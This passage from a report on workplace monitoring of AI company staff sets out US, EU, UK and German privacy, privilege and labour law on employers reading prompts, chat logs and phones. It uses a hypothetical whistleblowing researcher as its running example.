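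Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) tracked views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism. Views had been rising before the June 2013 disclosures of NSA surveillance, then dropped abruptly and kept declining. Marthews and Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* compared Google searches before and after the disclosures and found that people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the American government. Looking up a terrorist group on Wikipedia is legal, so many of the readers who stopped probably had nothing to hide.

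Neither study had a randomly chosen comparison group, and other news could have shifted what people looked up that summer. Both also concern governments and the general public rather than employers and their staff. An employer has less power than a state, but it is much more likely to act on what it reads, and it knows whose account it is looking at.

### How far this applies to AI researchers

The performance findings apply least well here. Much of the research comes from laboratory tasks and from jobs such as call-centre work, where an employer can count calls or errors. A researcher may spend a month on an idea that fails, and a count of her keystrokes would be a poor measure of whether she used the month well. Most studies also concern monitoring meant to assess workers, and Meta said it would never use MCI for that. Staff who believed that promise might have felt less pressure than the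 averages suggest, at least until June.

The stress result is a better guide, since it held across different kinds of monitoring. AI researchers are well paid and can often find another job, which may reduce the stress. But those with large unvested stock options could lose a lot of money if their employer misreads a log.

Monitoring's effect on the questions workers ask is the least certain and could be the largest. A researcher who avoids the company's assistant loses more than a Wikipedia reader who avoids an article, because the assistant now does much of the work. She will probably keep using it for code and become more careful about what else she tells it. She can ask a legal question on her own phone, but not one that depends on confidential results. If she drops that question, her company loses an early warning.

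## US privacy law on prompts, devices and accounts

Ines has good reason to be careful about what she types into her company's assistant, because American law lets an employer read most of what passes through its own systems. The law protects her personal accounts much more strongly. The main federal statute, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (ECPA), extended the rules on telephone tapping to email and other computer messages. One part covers messages in transit, and another covers stored messages.

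### Intercepting a message

The federal wiretapping statute, the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), makes it a crime to intentionally intercept these communications, and victims can also sue. Interception means acquiring the contents of a message with a device, and most federal appeals courts to consider the question require this to happen while the message is in transit. Under that reading, an employer that copies a prompt as it passes through the company's network may be intercepting it, but one that opens the saved chat later is not.

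Software that records typing on the laptop itself is harder to classify under privacy law. In *Rene v. G.F. Fishers* (2011), an employer put a keystroke logger on a shop computer, learned an employee's personal passwords and accessed her accounts. A federal court in Indiana dismissed her interception claim because the keystrokes had travelled only from the keyboard to the computer, but let her sue over the access to her accounts.

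Even an employer that intercepts messages can usually rely on an exception. The provider exception lets a company that runs a communications service intercept messages when this is necessary to run the service or to protect the company's rights or property. An AI company that hosts its own assistant could make a good case for using this exception to catch someone stealing model weights, but a weaker one for using it to find out who has been complaining.

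The business-use exception comes from the statute's definition of a device, which excludes certain telephone equipment used in the ordinary course of business. Courts have applied the exception to email, chat and internet use on company systems, according to *Workplace Monitoring Laws*, a guide by Johnson, a lawyer who advises employers. The employer needs a legitimate purpose, such as security or investigating misconduct. An employer listening to a phone call must stop once it realises the call is personal. That limit is hard to apply to software that copies every prompt before anyone reads it.

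In practice employers rely mostly on consent. Federal law requires the consent of only one party to the communication, unless the person intercepting it intends to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Employers get this consent by having staff sign a monitoring policy when they join.

### Opening a stored message

The Stored Communications Act is the part of ECPA that covers saved messages. Under the U.S. Code's *Unlawful access to stored communications*, a person commits an offence by intentionally accessing a communications service without authorisation and obtaining messages stored there. The section exempts access authorised by the service's provider, or by a user for that user's own messages.

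The Stored Communications Act's exemption for providers lets employers search their own servers. Richard Fraser, an insurance agent, said Nationwide ended his contract because he had complained about its conduct. Nationwide, which said he had been disloyal, had searched its server for his emails to find proof. In 2003 a federal appeals court held that the search did not breach the Act because Nationwide ran the system. An AI company that runs its own internal assistant is in the same position. The company's reason for opening Ines's log could still matter if she later sued for retaliation.

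When staff use ChatGPT or Claude on a company plan, OpenAI or Anthropic provides the service and authorises the employer to export data. The Stored Communications Act also lets a company that stores or processes data for customers disclose it with the subscriber's consent, and on a company plan the subscriber is the employer.

If Ines uses a personal plan, she is the subscriber. The U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010) bars services open to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of stored messages. It has no exception for an employer who merely wants to see them, so OpenAI could not send Ines's chats to her boss just because her boss asked.

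### Whether a prompt is a communication

Riana Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that federal communications privacy law covers both the prompt and the answer, although Congress wrote it with messages between people in mind. She cites the surveillance law specialists Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who concluded from the legislative history of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA) that a communication does not have to involve a second person. She adds that courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website's server as electronic communications for more than 20 years, and have counted search queries as the contents of communications.

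Federal investigators seem to agree. An agent who wanted a ChatGPT user's records applied for a warrant under the Stored Communications Act, although Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may only have copied the wording from a template. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's model.

Pfefferkorn's reading is persuasive, but the comparison with websites could also hurt users. Courts have often treated the company behind a website as a party to the exchange, and a party can consent to disclosure. If a court decided that OpenAI received Ines's prompts as a party, and didn't just store them, the ban on disclosure would protect her much less.

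### What the states add

Connecticut, New York and Delaware require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring, but staff have no right to refuse it. New York employers must give new hires written notice and post it at work. Delaware employers can give either a daily on-screen notice or a single notice that the employee acknowledges. Connecticut lets an employer monitor without notice if it has reasonable grounds to believe that an employee is breaking the law or violating the employer's legal rights, and the monitoring may produce evidence of this. An employer looking for a leaker would probably try to use that exception. The penalties are very small for a large AI company, starting at $500 and rising to $3,000 for repeated violations in New York and Connecticut, and set at $100 per violation in Delaware.

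Johnson lists eleven states, including California, Washington and Massachusetts, where recording a call requires the consent of everyone on it. These laws matter when an AI tool transcribes a meeting or a worker talks to a model aloud. Some, including Pennsylvania's, also cover written electronic messages. A signed monitoring policy shows that the employee consented, but not that the person she was talking to did.

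California's consumer privacy law has covered employees, job applicants and contract workers since January 2023, when an exemption for workplace data expired. A company large enough to be covered must tell staff what data it collects and why, and must limit collection and use to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to those purposes. Regulations in force since January 2026 also require a risk assessment before an employer uses software to infer a worker's reliability or behaviour from systematic observation, as some tools for finding leakers probably do.

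The law may also help Ines gather her own evidence. She can ask for the personal information the company holds about her, which should include prompts linked to her name, though the company may withhold trade secrets and legally privileged material. She can also ask it to delete her data, but it may keep what it needs for security or legal duties. If a company has actually removed the identifying details from its recordings, as Meta said it would, these rights no longer apply to them. Individuals can sue under this law only over certain data breaches, and state officials enforce the rest.

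### Reasonable expectation of privacy

Most states also allow a lawsuit for intrusion on privacy. The claimant must show that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy and that the intrusion would be highly offensive to a reasonable person. In California she can also rely on the state constitution, whose right to privacy binds private employers.

*Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009) shows how hard the second requirement is to meet. The director of a home for abused children hid a camera in an office that two women shared, to catch whoever was using a computer there to view pornography at night. The camera never recorded the women. California's Supreme Court agreed that they could reasonably expect that nobody would secretly film their office, but it rejected their claim because the surveillance was so limited.

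Government workers can also rely on the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. In 2010, the US Supreme Court ruled against a police officer in Ontario, California, whose department had read the texts on his work pager. The court held that the search was reasonable because it had a legitimate work purpose and was not excessive.

Adem, Mitchell and Pontious, in *Employee Privacy in the Age of AI Monitoring*, review these cases and argue that AI strains the courts' approach. A worker who signs a policy may understand that the company stores her prompts without realising that software could combine a year of them to judge her loyalty. A court could take that into account when deciding whether the intrusion was offensive. But many claims would fail before a court reached that question, because a clear policy makes it hard for a worker to argue that she expected privacy on a company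 system.

### Company accounts and work laptops

If Ines asks her question through a company account, she would probably lose a privacy argument, because she has signed the policy and her employer either runs the system or controls the subscription. In *Holmes v. Petrovich* (2011), a California appeals court applied the same reasoning to an employee who had emailed her lawyer from her work account about suing her employer. The company had warned staff that it might read their email, so the court held that the messages were not privileged. It compared her to someone consulting a lawyer loudly in the employer's conference room with the door open.

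A personal account on a work laptop gets more protection. The employer may be able to capture the text as Ines types it, if its policy covers this, and may search the copies left on the laptop. It is not allowed to use a saved password to open the account itself. A New York gym opened the Hotmail account of a former employee who had left his login on a company computer, and a federal court ruled in 2008 that this broke the Stored Communications Act. The gym's policy denied staff any privacy on its own systems, but that did not extend to Hotmail.

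The wording of the policy also matters. In *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency* (2010), an employee used a company laptop to write to her lawyer from a personal email account, and the company later recovered the messages from the laptop. New Jersey's highest court held that she could still expect them to stay private because the policy was ambiguous, and that the company's ownership of the laptop was not decisive. The ruling could help Ines somewhat, but it concerned messages to a lawyer rather than a chatbot.

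### A personal account on a personal phone

If Ines uses her own ChatGPT account on her own phone, off the company's network, her employer normally has no lawful way to read the chat without her consent or a court case. Management software on the phone can weaken this protection. Johnson advises employers to confine such software to a separate work area and promise not to look at personal apps and messages outside it. An employer that looks anyway risks a privacy claim.

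If Ines sues for retaliation, the company can demand relevant chats from her directly. *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026), a guide by the law firm Katten, explains that a user who can log in and export a chat history probably controls it for this purpose. Once she expects a lawsuit, she has to preserve relevant chats, and a court can penalise her for deleting them. Deleting a chat may not erase it anyway. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete.

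### Chatbots and legal privilege

Whether Ines can withhold those chats depends on two protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work product doctrine covers material prepared for litigation, such as notes on strategy.

Judge Jed Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, refused both protections to a man who had used a chatbot to plan his defence. Prosecutors had charged Bradley Heppner, a finance executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he received a subpoena, he used Claude to prepare reports on what he might argue, though his lawyer had not asked him to. FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording the chats, which he claimed were privileged.

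Rakoff ruled that Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim of attorney-client privilege. He added that the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and to disclose them to third parties, including regulators. He found the purpose of the chats a closer question, but Heppner had acted on his own initiative and Claude tells users that it cannot give formal legal advice. Sending the chats to his lawyer later did not make them privileged. Rakoff also held that Heppner gave up any privilege over information from his lawyer by typing it into Claude.

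Judge Rakoff rejected the work-product claim because he reads the doctrine as protecting a lawyer's thinking, and the lawyer had not directed the work. He left open whether a chatbot could count as a lawyer's agent if the lawyer had told the client to use it.

The New York City Bar Association's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Privilege* criticises Rakoff's reasoning on confidentiality. Email and cloud companies reserve similar rights over customers' data, yet lawyers use those services without losing privilege. The association also thinks a model is very unlikely to reproduce one user's chat, so the real risk is the stored log. These are good objections, but they don't affect Rakoff's point that Claude is not a lawyer.

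Several courts have since been more willing to protect work product. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a magistrate judge in Colorado, considered a case close to what Ines might face. Archie Morgan says V2X dismissed him because of his race and national origin and for whistleblowing. The company says it acted on a workplace complaint after an investigation with more than 30 witnesses. Morgan was representing himself with the help of AI, and V2X wanted to know which tool he used.

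Dominguez Braswell held that the rule in federal civil cases protects material a party prepares, with or without a lawyer. Typing the material into a chatbot does not normally waive the protection, because that doesn't give the material to the opponent. She thought it reasonable to expect some privacy from tools designed to invite candid disclosure. But she ordered Morgan to name any tool he had put V2X's confidential information into, and barred him from putting more into ordinary versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

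A magistrate judge in Michigan had already denied two companies access to a self-represented woman's AI materials, according to Proskauer's *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI-Assisted Litigation Work Product*. The law firm Jones Walker reports that in June 2026 a Texas judge protected a litigant's ChatGPT conversations and a New York judge blocked a subpoena for another litigant's whole ChatGPT account. A Massachusetts court, however, likened its case to Heppner's and refused to protect ChatGPT output that no lawyer had directed, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Powerful Tool but Not an Attorney*.

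These are trial-level rulings, so none binds other courts. Gunderson Dettmer's *AI Tools And Confidentiality* (late October 2026) notes that most of the protective rulings involved people without lawyers or a state rule that expressly covers a party's own materials. They also concerned work product and did not make a chatbot's advice privileged.

For a worker like Ines, legal protection for her chatbot conversations depends mostly on when she has them. When she first asks whether someone can be fired for reporting a safety gap, she has no lawyer and may not be thinking of a lawsuit. Even the generous rulings probably don't protect that question, because they cover preparation for litigation. If the company dismisses her and she sues without a lawyer, her notes to a chatbot about the case have a good chance of protection. If she hires a lawyer but keeps consulting the chatbot on her own, a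 court that follows Rakoff could order her to hand over the chats. She would do better to ask the lawyer first, from her own phone.

Law firms advise companies to use enterprise accounts for sensitive matters, since stricter contracts may support a claim of confidentiality. That advice is dangerous for a whistleblower, because the employer controls the account and is the likely opponent in a dispute.

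Managers also leave evidence in their chatbot prompts. Wilentz's *Is Your AI Chat History Discoverable?* (2026), a law firm's note for employers, gives the hypothetical example of a supervisor asking a chatbot how to "document a problem employee before firing her". In a retaliation case, Ines's lawyer would want to find a prompt like that.

### A demand to unlock a phone

A private employer can ask workers to unlock their personal phones, as OpenAI did when it inspected researchers' phones, and no general federal law forbids this. The employer cannot take a phone by force, and the police would normally need a warrant to search it. But if the owner agrees, she has authorised the search.

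That agreement may mean little if refusing could cost her the job, but courts don't usually treat the threat of a lawful dismissal as duress that cancels consent. A New Jersey restaurant still lost a case on this point after its managers used a hostess's password to enter a private online group where staff complained about work. She had given them the password, but she testified that she expected trouble if she refused. In 2009 a federal judge upheld the jury's finding that the managers had broken the Stored Communications Act. A jury can therefore reject consent given under pressure, though few workers will want to risk their careers on that.

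Section 980 of California's Labor Code forbids employers to require or request that an employee or applicant open personal social media in the employer's presence, divulge its contents or reveal a password for it. The statute defines social media broadly enough to include text messages, email, photographs and online accounts, so a personal ChatGPT account should count. Employers may not punish anyone for refusing such a request.

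Section 980 preserves an employer's existing right to ask for personal social media that it reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct or lawbreaking, provided it uses the material only for that investigation or a related proceeding. The employer may also demand the password to a device it issued.

Suppose Ines's company is investigating a leak and asks her to unlock her own phone and scroll through her chats while an investigator watches. If it has evidence linking her to the leak, it has a fair argument for requesting the relevant messages. But it would struggle to show a reasonable belief that each person's phone was relevant if it asked all 120 people who could open the leaked files to do this.

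Ines could also argue that, on a strict reading, the company may ask her for particular messages but may not watch her scroll through her account. The exception mentions only requests to "divulge" material, and separate clauses ban asking for passwords and asking someone to open an account in front of the employer. The company's lawyers would reply that the exception covers any reasonable way of showing the messages.

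Section 980 does not protect a worker who refuses a lawful request, and an at-will employer may dismiss her for refusing. Contract workers have even less protection, because the section mentions only employees and applicants. About half the states have comparable laws on personal accounts, with varying exceptions. Elsewhere, a worker who decides to cooperate can at least ask for a written agreement that limits the search to one app or one week's messages, and for a lawyer to be present before she unlocks anything.

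## European and UK privacy law on monitoring workers

The monitoring policy that Ines signed would settle most arguments about her work account in the United States, but few in Europe. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to her prompts no matter who owns the computer, so her employer has to justify both keeping them and any later use of them. The regulation also applies to the European offices of American companies, even if they store the logs in California.

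### Why consent rarely works

An employer needs one of six legal grounds to handle personal data. One is consent, which is valid only if the person gives it freely and can withdraw it without negative consequences. Few employees can comfortably refuse their employer, so European regulators treat consent to monitoring at work as invalid in most cases.

Consent can be valid if workers can refuse without being left worse off. On that condition, an AI company could ask for volunteers to record their screens for a training dataset. Meta's American programme would not have met the condition when it began, because staff could not refuse.

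### Legitimate interests

Employers mostly rely on another ground, legitimate interests. The employer must have a real and lawful purpose, the monitoring must be necessary for that purpose, and the worker's interests must not outweigh the employer's.

An AI company that fears the theft of its model weights can easily show a purpose for monitoring its workers. Ireland's regulator accepts that employers have a legitimate interest in protecting their business, within limits, according to *Watching the clock* by the law firm Arthur Cox.

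Necessity is harder to show. A company can protect weights by restricting who may open them and flagging large transfers, without reading anyone's prompts. Reading prompts is easier to justify when the danger lies in the text itself, as when a worker asks an unfiltered model for help with a pathogen. Even then, software can scan the text and pass only flagged exchanges to an investigator, which intrudes less than letting managers browse.

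The balance depends on what the record contains, what the worker could reasonably expect and what might happen to her as a result. Because people write prompts candidly, an employer needs a stronger reason to read them than to check a list of sign-ins.

France's data protection regulator, CNIL, found that Amazon had failed this test in its French warehouses and fined it €32 million in December 2023. Each worker's scanner recorded when they shelved an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last one, or stopped scanning for more than a minute. CNIL accepted that Amazon needed to manage quality and safety, but noted that the company already had many other real-time figures for doing so. Amazon strongly disagreed. The same reasoning would count against an AI company that already logs file access, code changes and network traffic and wants to read prompts as well.

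In March 2026 CNIL issued a recommendation on the web filters that many companies place between their staff and the internet, which can also capture prompts to outside chatbots. Employers can use legitimate interests as the legal basis for these filters if they document how they weighed those interests against workers' rights, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. CNIL rejected the idea that the GDPR's general duty to keep data secure is enough to require a filter, so employers can't skip this balancing by claiming a legal obligation.

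### Notice, reuse and impact assessments

The employer must tell workers what it collects, why, for how long and who will receive it. A line in the handbook saying that the company "may monitor its systems" would not tell Ines that investigators can read her conversations with the assistant.

Purpose limitation restricts how the company may reuse the log. Whether a new use is compatible with the original one depends on how closely the two are linked, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect the person. A company that keeps prompts for security can probably use them to investigate a theft. It would have much more trouble using them to rate a worker's performance or to identify staff who criticise management. In its recommendation on web filters, CNIL (2026) applied the same rule to security data and warned against excessive surveillance of staff.

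Before starting monitoring that is likely to put workers at high risk, the employer must also write an impact assessment setting out the risks and how it will reduce them. For web filters, CNIL requires one if at least two of four conditions hold: sensitive data, large-scale collection, vulnerable people and systematic monitoring. European regulators count employees as vulnerable because of their employer's power over them, and logging every prompt is systematic monitoring. By that test, an AI company that logs its staff's prompts needs an assessment in nearly every case. Ireland's regulator will ask to see the assessment if a worker complains, according to RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work*, a commentary by an academic who studies workplace monitoring.

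### The right to a copy

Ines could ask her employer for a copy of her personal data, including her prompts and the model's answers. The company normally has a month to reply. It may remove trade secrets, such as the model's test scores, but can't refuse the whole request because of them.

Ines may also be able to learn when the company looked at her log. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of a Finnish bank employee, also a customer of the bank, whose colleagues had examined his account records. It held that he was entitled to know the dates and purposes of those searches, but ordinarily not the names of the staff who made them. The dates could be the most useful part for a whistleblower. If Ines wrote to a regulator on a Monday and someone opened a year of her prompts that Thursday, she would have evidence of motive.

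### A €40,000 fine for screenshots and idle time

CNIL applied most of these rules to a small French estate agency in December 2024. The company had installed tracking software called Time Doctor on the computers of some staff who worked from home, according to Botchorichvili's privacy law newsletter article *France*. Lewis Silkin's *Property watch* (2025) explains that the software counted a worker as idle if she didn't touch the keyboard or mouse for a set period of 3 to 15 minutes. The company could deduct idle time from her pay unless she justified it or made up the time. The software also timed her use of websites and programs and took screenshots as often as her managers chose.

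Two cameras in the office continuously recorded video and sound of staff at work and on their breaks. The company said this was to prevent theft. Supervisors could watch live on their phones.

CNIL found that the tracking was too intrusive for the company to rely on legitimate interests, which left it with no legal basis. Arthur Cox's *Employee monitoring at work* (2025) lists the other breaches: the company had not properly informed staff or written an impact assessment, and several people shared one administrator login, so nobody could trace who had viewed the tracking data. Meta's exposed tables had a similar weakness on a far larger scale.

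According to HR Policy Global's *GDPR*, a note from an employers' association, the company argued that the measures had lasted only 11 weeks and that it had explained the software to staff in person. But Arthur Cox says the software was in use from September 2021 to October 2022. CNIL set the fine at €40,000 because the company was small.

GDPR fines can reach 4% of worldwide annual turnover, so the maximum is higher for a large AI company. But fines for monitoring staff have mostly been modest. Employee monitoring was one of CNIL's three main subjects of enforcement in 2025, according to its *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026), though two fines involving advertising cookies made up €475 million of the roughly €487 million it imposed that year. The Paris department store La Samaritaine paid €100,000 for hiding cameras in its stockrooms.

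### Bărbulescu v. Romania

Courts also assess the monitoring of workers under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to private life and correspondence. The convention binds 46 countries, including the United Kingdom, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg interprets it.

*Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a European Court of Human Rights judgment, concerns Bogdan Bărbulescu, who worked for a private company in Romania that banned personal use of its computers. The company had asked him to set up a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers. In 2007 it monitored his messages for several days, confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included messages to his brother and his fiancée about his health and sex life, and then dismissed him. The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

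In 2017 the Strasbourg court ruled by eleven votes to six that Romania had failed to protect his rights, because its courts had not properly weighed his privacy against the company's interests. It held that an employer cannot reduce private life at work to zero, even by banning personal use. The court then listed what national courts must check. The factors concern all monitoring of correspondence, so they fit a prompt log well. Suppose that Ines works in Dublin and her company reads her log while looking for a leaker:

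- **Notice.** The company must have told her beforehand that it might monitor her, and the notice must be clear about the kind of monitoring, according to the court's own European Court of Human Rights (2020) questions and answers on the case. A warning about network security would probably not cover reading her chats.
- **Extent.** Checking when she used the assistant intrudes less than reading what she wrote. A court would also ask how many days the search covered and how many people saw the results.
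- **Reasons.** Reading content needs a weightier justification than checking the times of messages. Evidence that points to Ines is a much better reason than her being one of 120 people who could open the leaked file.
- **Gentler alternatives.** The company could have searched for phrases from the leaked document first. An export that also collects 12 hours of surrounding conversation is hard to defend if a narrower one would have answered the question.
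- **Consequences.** A court would look at what happened to her and whether the company used the results for the purpose it had declared. It would look hard at a company that searched for a leaker, found none, and dismissed her for something else in the log.
- **Safeguards.** The company should not be able to open the content unless it has warned her of that possibility, and she must be able to challenge the monitoring before a court.

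A company would have a good case if it gave clear notice and had an independent investigator search a few days of a worker's prompts for leaked text, but not if it let her manager read a year of her prompts after she had complained.

Employers can sometimes monitor workers without telling them. In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a Spanish supermarket could use hidden cameras on its cashiers for ten days, because it reasonably suspected serious theft and the losses were large. An AI company could make a similar argument about an employee it suspected of copying model weights, but a vague fear of leaks would not be enough. Germany's highest labour court similarly held in 2017 that an employer could not use evidence from a secret keystroke logger against a web developer whom it had no concrete reason to suspect.

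A worker who wins in Strasbourg may receive little money. The court awarded Bărbulescu his legal costs but no damages. For most workers, the factors are more useful for contesting a dismissal in national courts.

### Works councils

All of these rules leave the decision to monitor with the employer, and workers who contest it usually do so afterwards. In Germany, staff can intervene before monitoring starts. Employees in workplaces with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council, which has a right of co-determination on certain subjects. Co-determination goes further than a right to information or consultation, because the employer can't act until the council agrees or a conciliation board settles the dispute.

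One of those subjects, under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, is the introduction of technical systems intended to monitor the behaviour or performance of staff. The courts have long read "intended to" as "capable of", so the rule covers almost any software that records who did what, whatever the employer's motives.

In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court considered how this applies to ChatGPT. A medical technology manufacturer had published guidelines encouraging staff to use AI tools if they wished, through a browser and with private accounts they paid for themselves. Its works council asked for an injunction requiring the company to block the tools and take down the guidelines, according to the lawyers Fingerle and Schubert (2024).

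The court refused the works council's request. Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024) explains that the company had not installed ChatGPT on its devices and had no access to employees' private accounts, so it could not see the prompts, although OpenAI could. The company already had an agreement with the council on the use of browsers. The court also found that the guidelines dealt with how staff did their work, which an employer may decide alone.

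The result would probably be different for the work accounts that AI companies' staff use. HR Policy Global (2024) advises employers who want to rely on the ruling not to monitor network traffic or contract with OpenAI for log data. An enterprise plan that lets the employer export prompts goes against the advice on log data, and a company that runs its own model has even more access. So an AI company with a German works council should expect to negotiate over its assistant. The council could ask for a ban on using prompts in performance reviews, a short retention period, or the right to take part in any search of an individual's log.

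The Hamburg decision came from a first-instance court in urgent proceedings, so it doesn't bind other courts. Later rulings on related points have been more favourable to staff. In July 2024 Germany's Federal Labour Court held that a shop's headset system required co-determination because managers could listen in, even though it recorded nothing. The local works council still lost because the right belonged to the company-wide council. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre, near Paris, suspended a company's new AI tools because the company had started a pilot before its works council gave its opinion. French works councils must be consulted but have no veto, and the ruling gave the right to consultation some force.

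The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2024 that an agreement between an employer and a works council must itself comply with the GDPR, so a council can't agree to weaker data protection than the regulation requires.

### The UK guidance

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, published its guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023, replacing a chapter of a 2011 code. The guidance, still in place in 2026, sets out how the ICO interprets the law but is not itself law. According to the ICO's *Employment practices and data protection*, it covers gig workers as well as employees. This matters for the contract workers who grade models' answers.

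The ICO asks employers to identify a lawful ground for monitoring, tell workers about it in language they can understand, keep only relevant information, assess any high-risk monitoring beforehand and give workers their data on request. It accepts covert monitoring only in exceptional cases, such as suspected crime or gross misconduct, and wants senior management to approve it.

The main recent change is the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose data protection provisions the ICO now lists as in force. The act created "recognised legitimate interests", purposes such as detecting or preventing crime for which an organisation no longer has to balance its interests against the individual's. A British AI company investigating the suspected theft of model weights could rely on the crime purpose, though it would still have to show that reading workers' prompts was necessary. Talking to a journalist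 usually breaks a contract rather than the criminal law, so a search for a leaker would normally still need the balancing test. The act also limits people's right to a copy of their personal data to what a reasonable and proportionate search would find.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and it applies when an employer uses AI for monitoring. Software that analyses a stored log and rates the people in it could be an AI system, but the log itself is not.

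The act treats as high-risk any system intended to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers. An employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives before using such a system, and must assign trained people to oversee it. Workers will also be able to ask for an explanation of decisions that the system contributed to. RTÉ's commentator thinks Meta's recording tool would clearly fall in this category if Meta used it in Ireland. This is debatable because Meta built the tool to gather training data rather than to evaluate anyone. A tool that searches staff messages for a likely leaker fits the wording better.

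An amending law in July 2026 postponed these duties for workplace systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) exempts a system already in use by then until someone significantly changes its design. An employer that installs a monitoring tool in 2027 could therefore avoid the new duties for some time. The GDPR's rules on notice and impact assessments apply in the meantime.

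Since 2 February 2025, employers have been banned from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The amendment did not postpone this ban. The European Commission's guidelines confine it to systems that use biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the rhythm of someone's typing. It would therefore cover software that judged Ines to be anxious from how she typed, but not software that reached the same conclusion from the words of her prompts. Software of the second kind might still count as high-risk and would still need a legal ground under the GDPR.

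## Labour and speech rights of AI workers

Privacy law governs whether an employer may read what its workers type, but whether it may dismiss them for what they say is a separate matter. The First Amendment restrains only the government, although many American workers believe it protects them from being dismissed for their speech. A private AI company that dismisses a researcher for criticising its models on television does not breach the First Amendment.

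### Whom the First Amendment protects

Public employees can rely on the First Amendment because their employer is the government. Suppose Ines worked for a federal office that tests AI models and, in her own time, wrote a newspaper article about a danger she had seen. Courts would ask whether she spoke as a citizen on a matter of public concern, and whether her interest in speaking outweighed the office's interest in running smoothly. But in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. The article would therefore have more constitutional protection than a memo to her supervisor making the same point.

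Private companies can use the First Amendment against the state. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X against part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderate content such as hate speech. AI companies could make a similar argument against a law that forced them to publish opinions about their own models. Their staff could use the First Amendment to challenge a dismissal only if the government were behind it, for example if an official had threatened the company with regulatory trouble unless it silenced a critic.

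### State laws that reach private employers

Connecticut extends free speech protection to private workplaces. Under section 31-51q of its general statutes, an employer that disciplines or dismisses an employee for exercising First Amendment rights, or similar rights under the state constitution, owes her damages. Her speech must concern a matter of public interest and must not substantially interfere with her work or her working relationship with the employer. The interference exception is easy for employers to invoke, since most executives would say that public criticism had damaged the relationship.

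Connecticut's Supreme Court has also protected some of what employees say as part of their jobs. In *Trusz v. UBS Realty Investors* (2015), a manager said that his company had dismissed him for complaining internally that it had overvalued properties. The court held that the state constitution can protect such complaints when they concern serious wrongdoing or threats to health and safety. This protection would be useful to AI safety researchers, but few of them work in Connecticut.

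California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, protects some kinds of employee speech. Sections 1101 and 1102 of its Labor Code forbid employers to control employees' political activities or threaten to fire them over those activities. The state's Supreme Court held in 1979 that these sections cover campaigning for a cause as well as for a candidate. Section 232.5 forbids employers to punish employees for disclosing information about working conditions, but doesn't permit employees to disclose trade secrets. Ines could tell a reporter that her team works until midnight before each release, but the section wouldn't protect her if she published the results table.

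### Section 7 and concerted activity

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector workers a right to speak and act together, whether or not they have a union. Section 7 protects "concerted activities for the purpose of collective bargaining or other mutual aid or protection". This covers two engineers who complain together about their hours, or one who asks colleagues to sign a petition about working hours. Activity is concerted if an employee acts with others, on their behalf, or to get them to act, but a purely personal complaint does not count.

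Well-paid researchers have the same rights under the National Labor Relations Act as factory workers, unless they are supervisors or managers. Congress excluded supervisors in 1947 because it thought employers were entitled to loyalty from the people who exercise authority for them. A supervisor is someone who can use her own judgment to hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or to effectively recommend such decisions. The Supreme Court later excluded managers who make company policy. A research lead who assigns experiments to five people may therefore have no protection, while a more senior scientist who works alone probably does.

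Congress also excluded independent contractors in 1947. Three years earlier, the Supreme Court had treated newspaper sellers as employees, and Congress objected that people who run their own businesses live on profits rather than wages. Many freelancers who grade models' answers have contracts that call them independent, but their legal status depends on who actually controls the work.

A worker whose employer punishes her for concerted activity cannot sue under the National Labor Relations Act herself. She has six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the act. The agency's general counsel then decides whether to prosecute, and no court can review a decision not to (The Legal 500, *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey*, 2026).

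### Watching people organise

Employers may not spy on concerted activity. They may notice what workers do openly, such as handing out leaflets at the entrance, but they may not go out of their way to find out who is organising. Employers also break the law if they give workers the impression that the company is watching them organise, even if it isn't.

A company that already logs every prompt for security doesn't break this rule just because some prompts mention a union. But it probably does break the rule if it searches the logs for the word "petition" after flyers appear in the office. If a manager tells Ines that he hears she has been asking the assistant about unions, the remark alone could be unlawful.

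In 2022 the NLRB's general counsel at the time proposed going further. According to National Law Review, she argued in a memo that tracking workers' movements, recording their conversations and monitoring their computers could deter them from organising, and she raised similar concerns about software that manages staff with the resulting data. She urged the Board to adopt a new framework (Holland & Knight, 2025), but it never did, and an acting general counsel rescinded the memo in 2025, according to the NLRB. The older rule against spying still applies, but it depends heavily on the employer's reason for looking, which workers can rarely see.

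### Rules that may discourage organising

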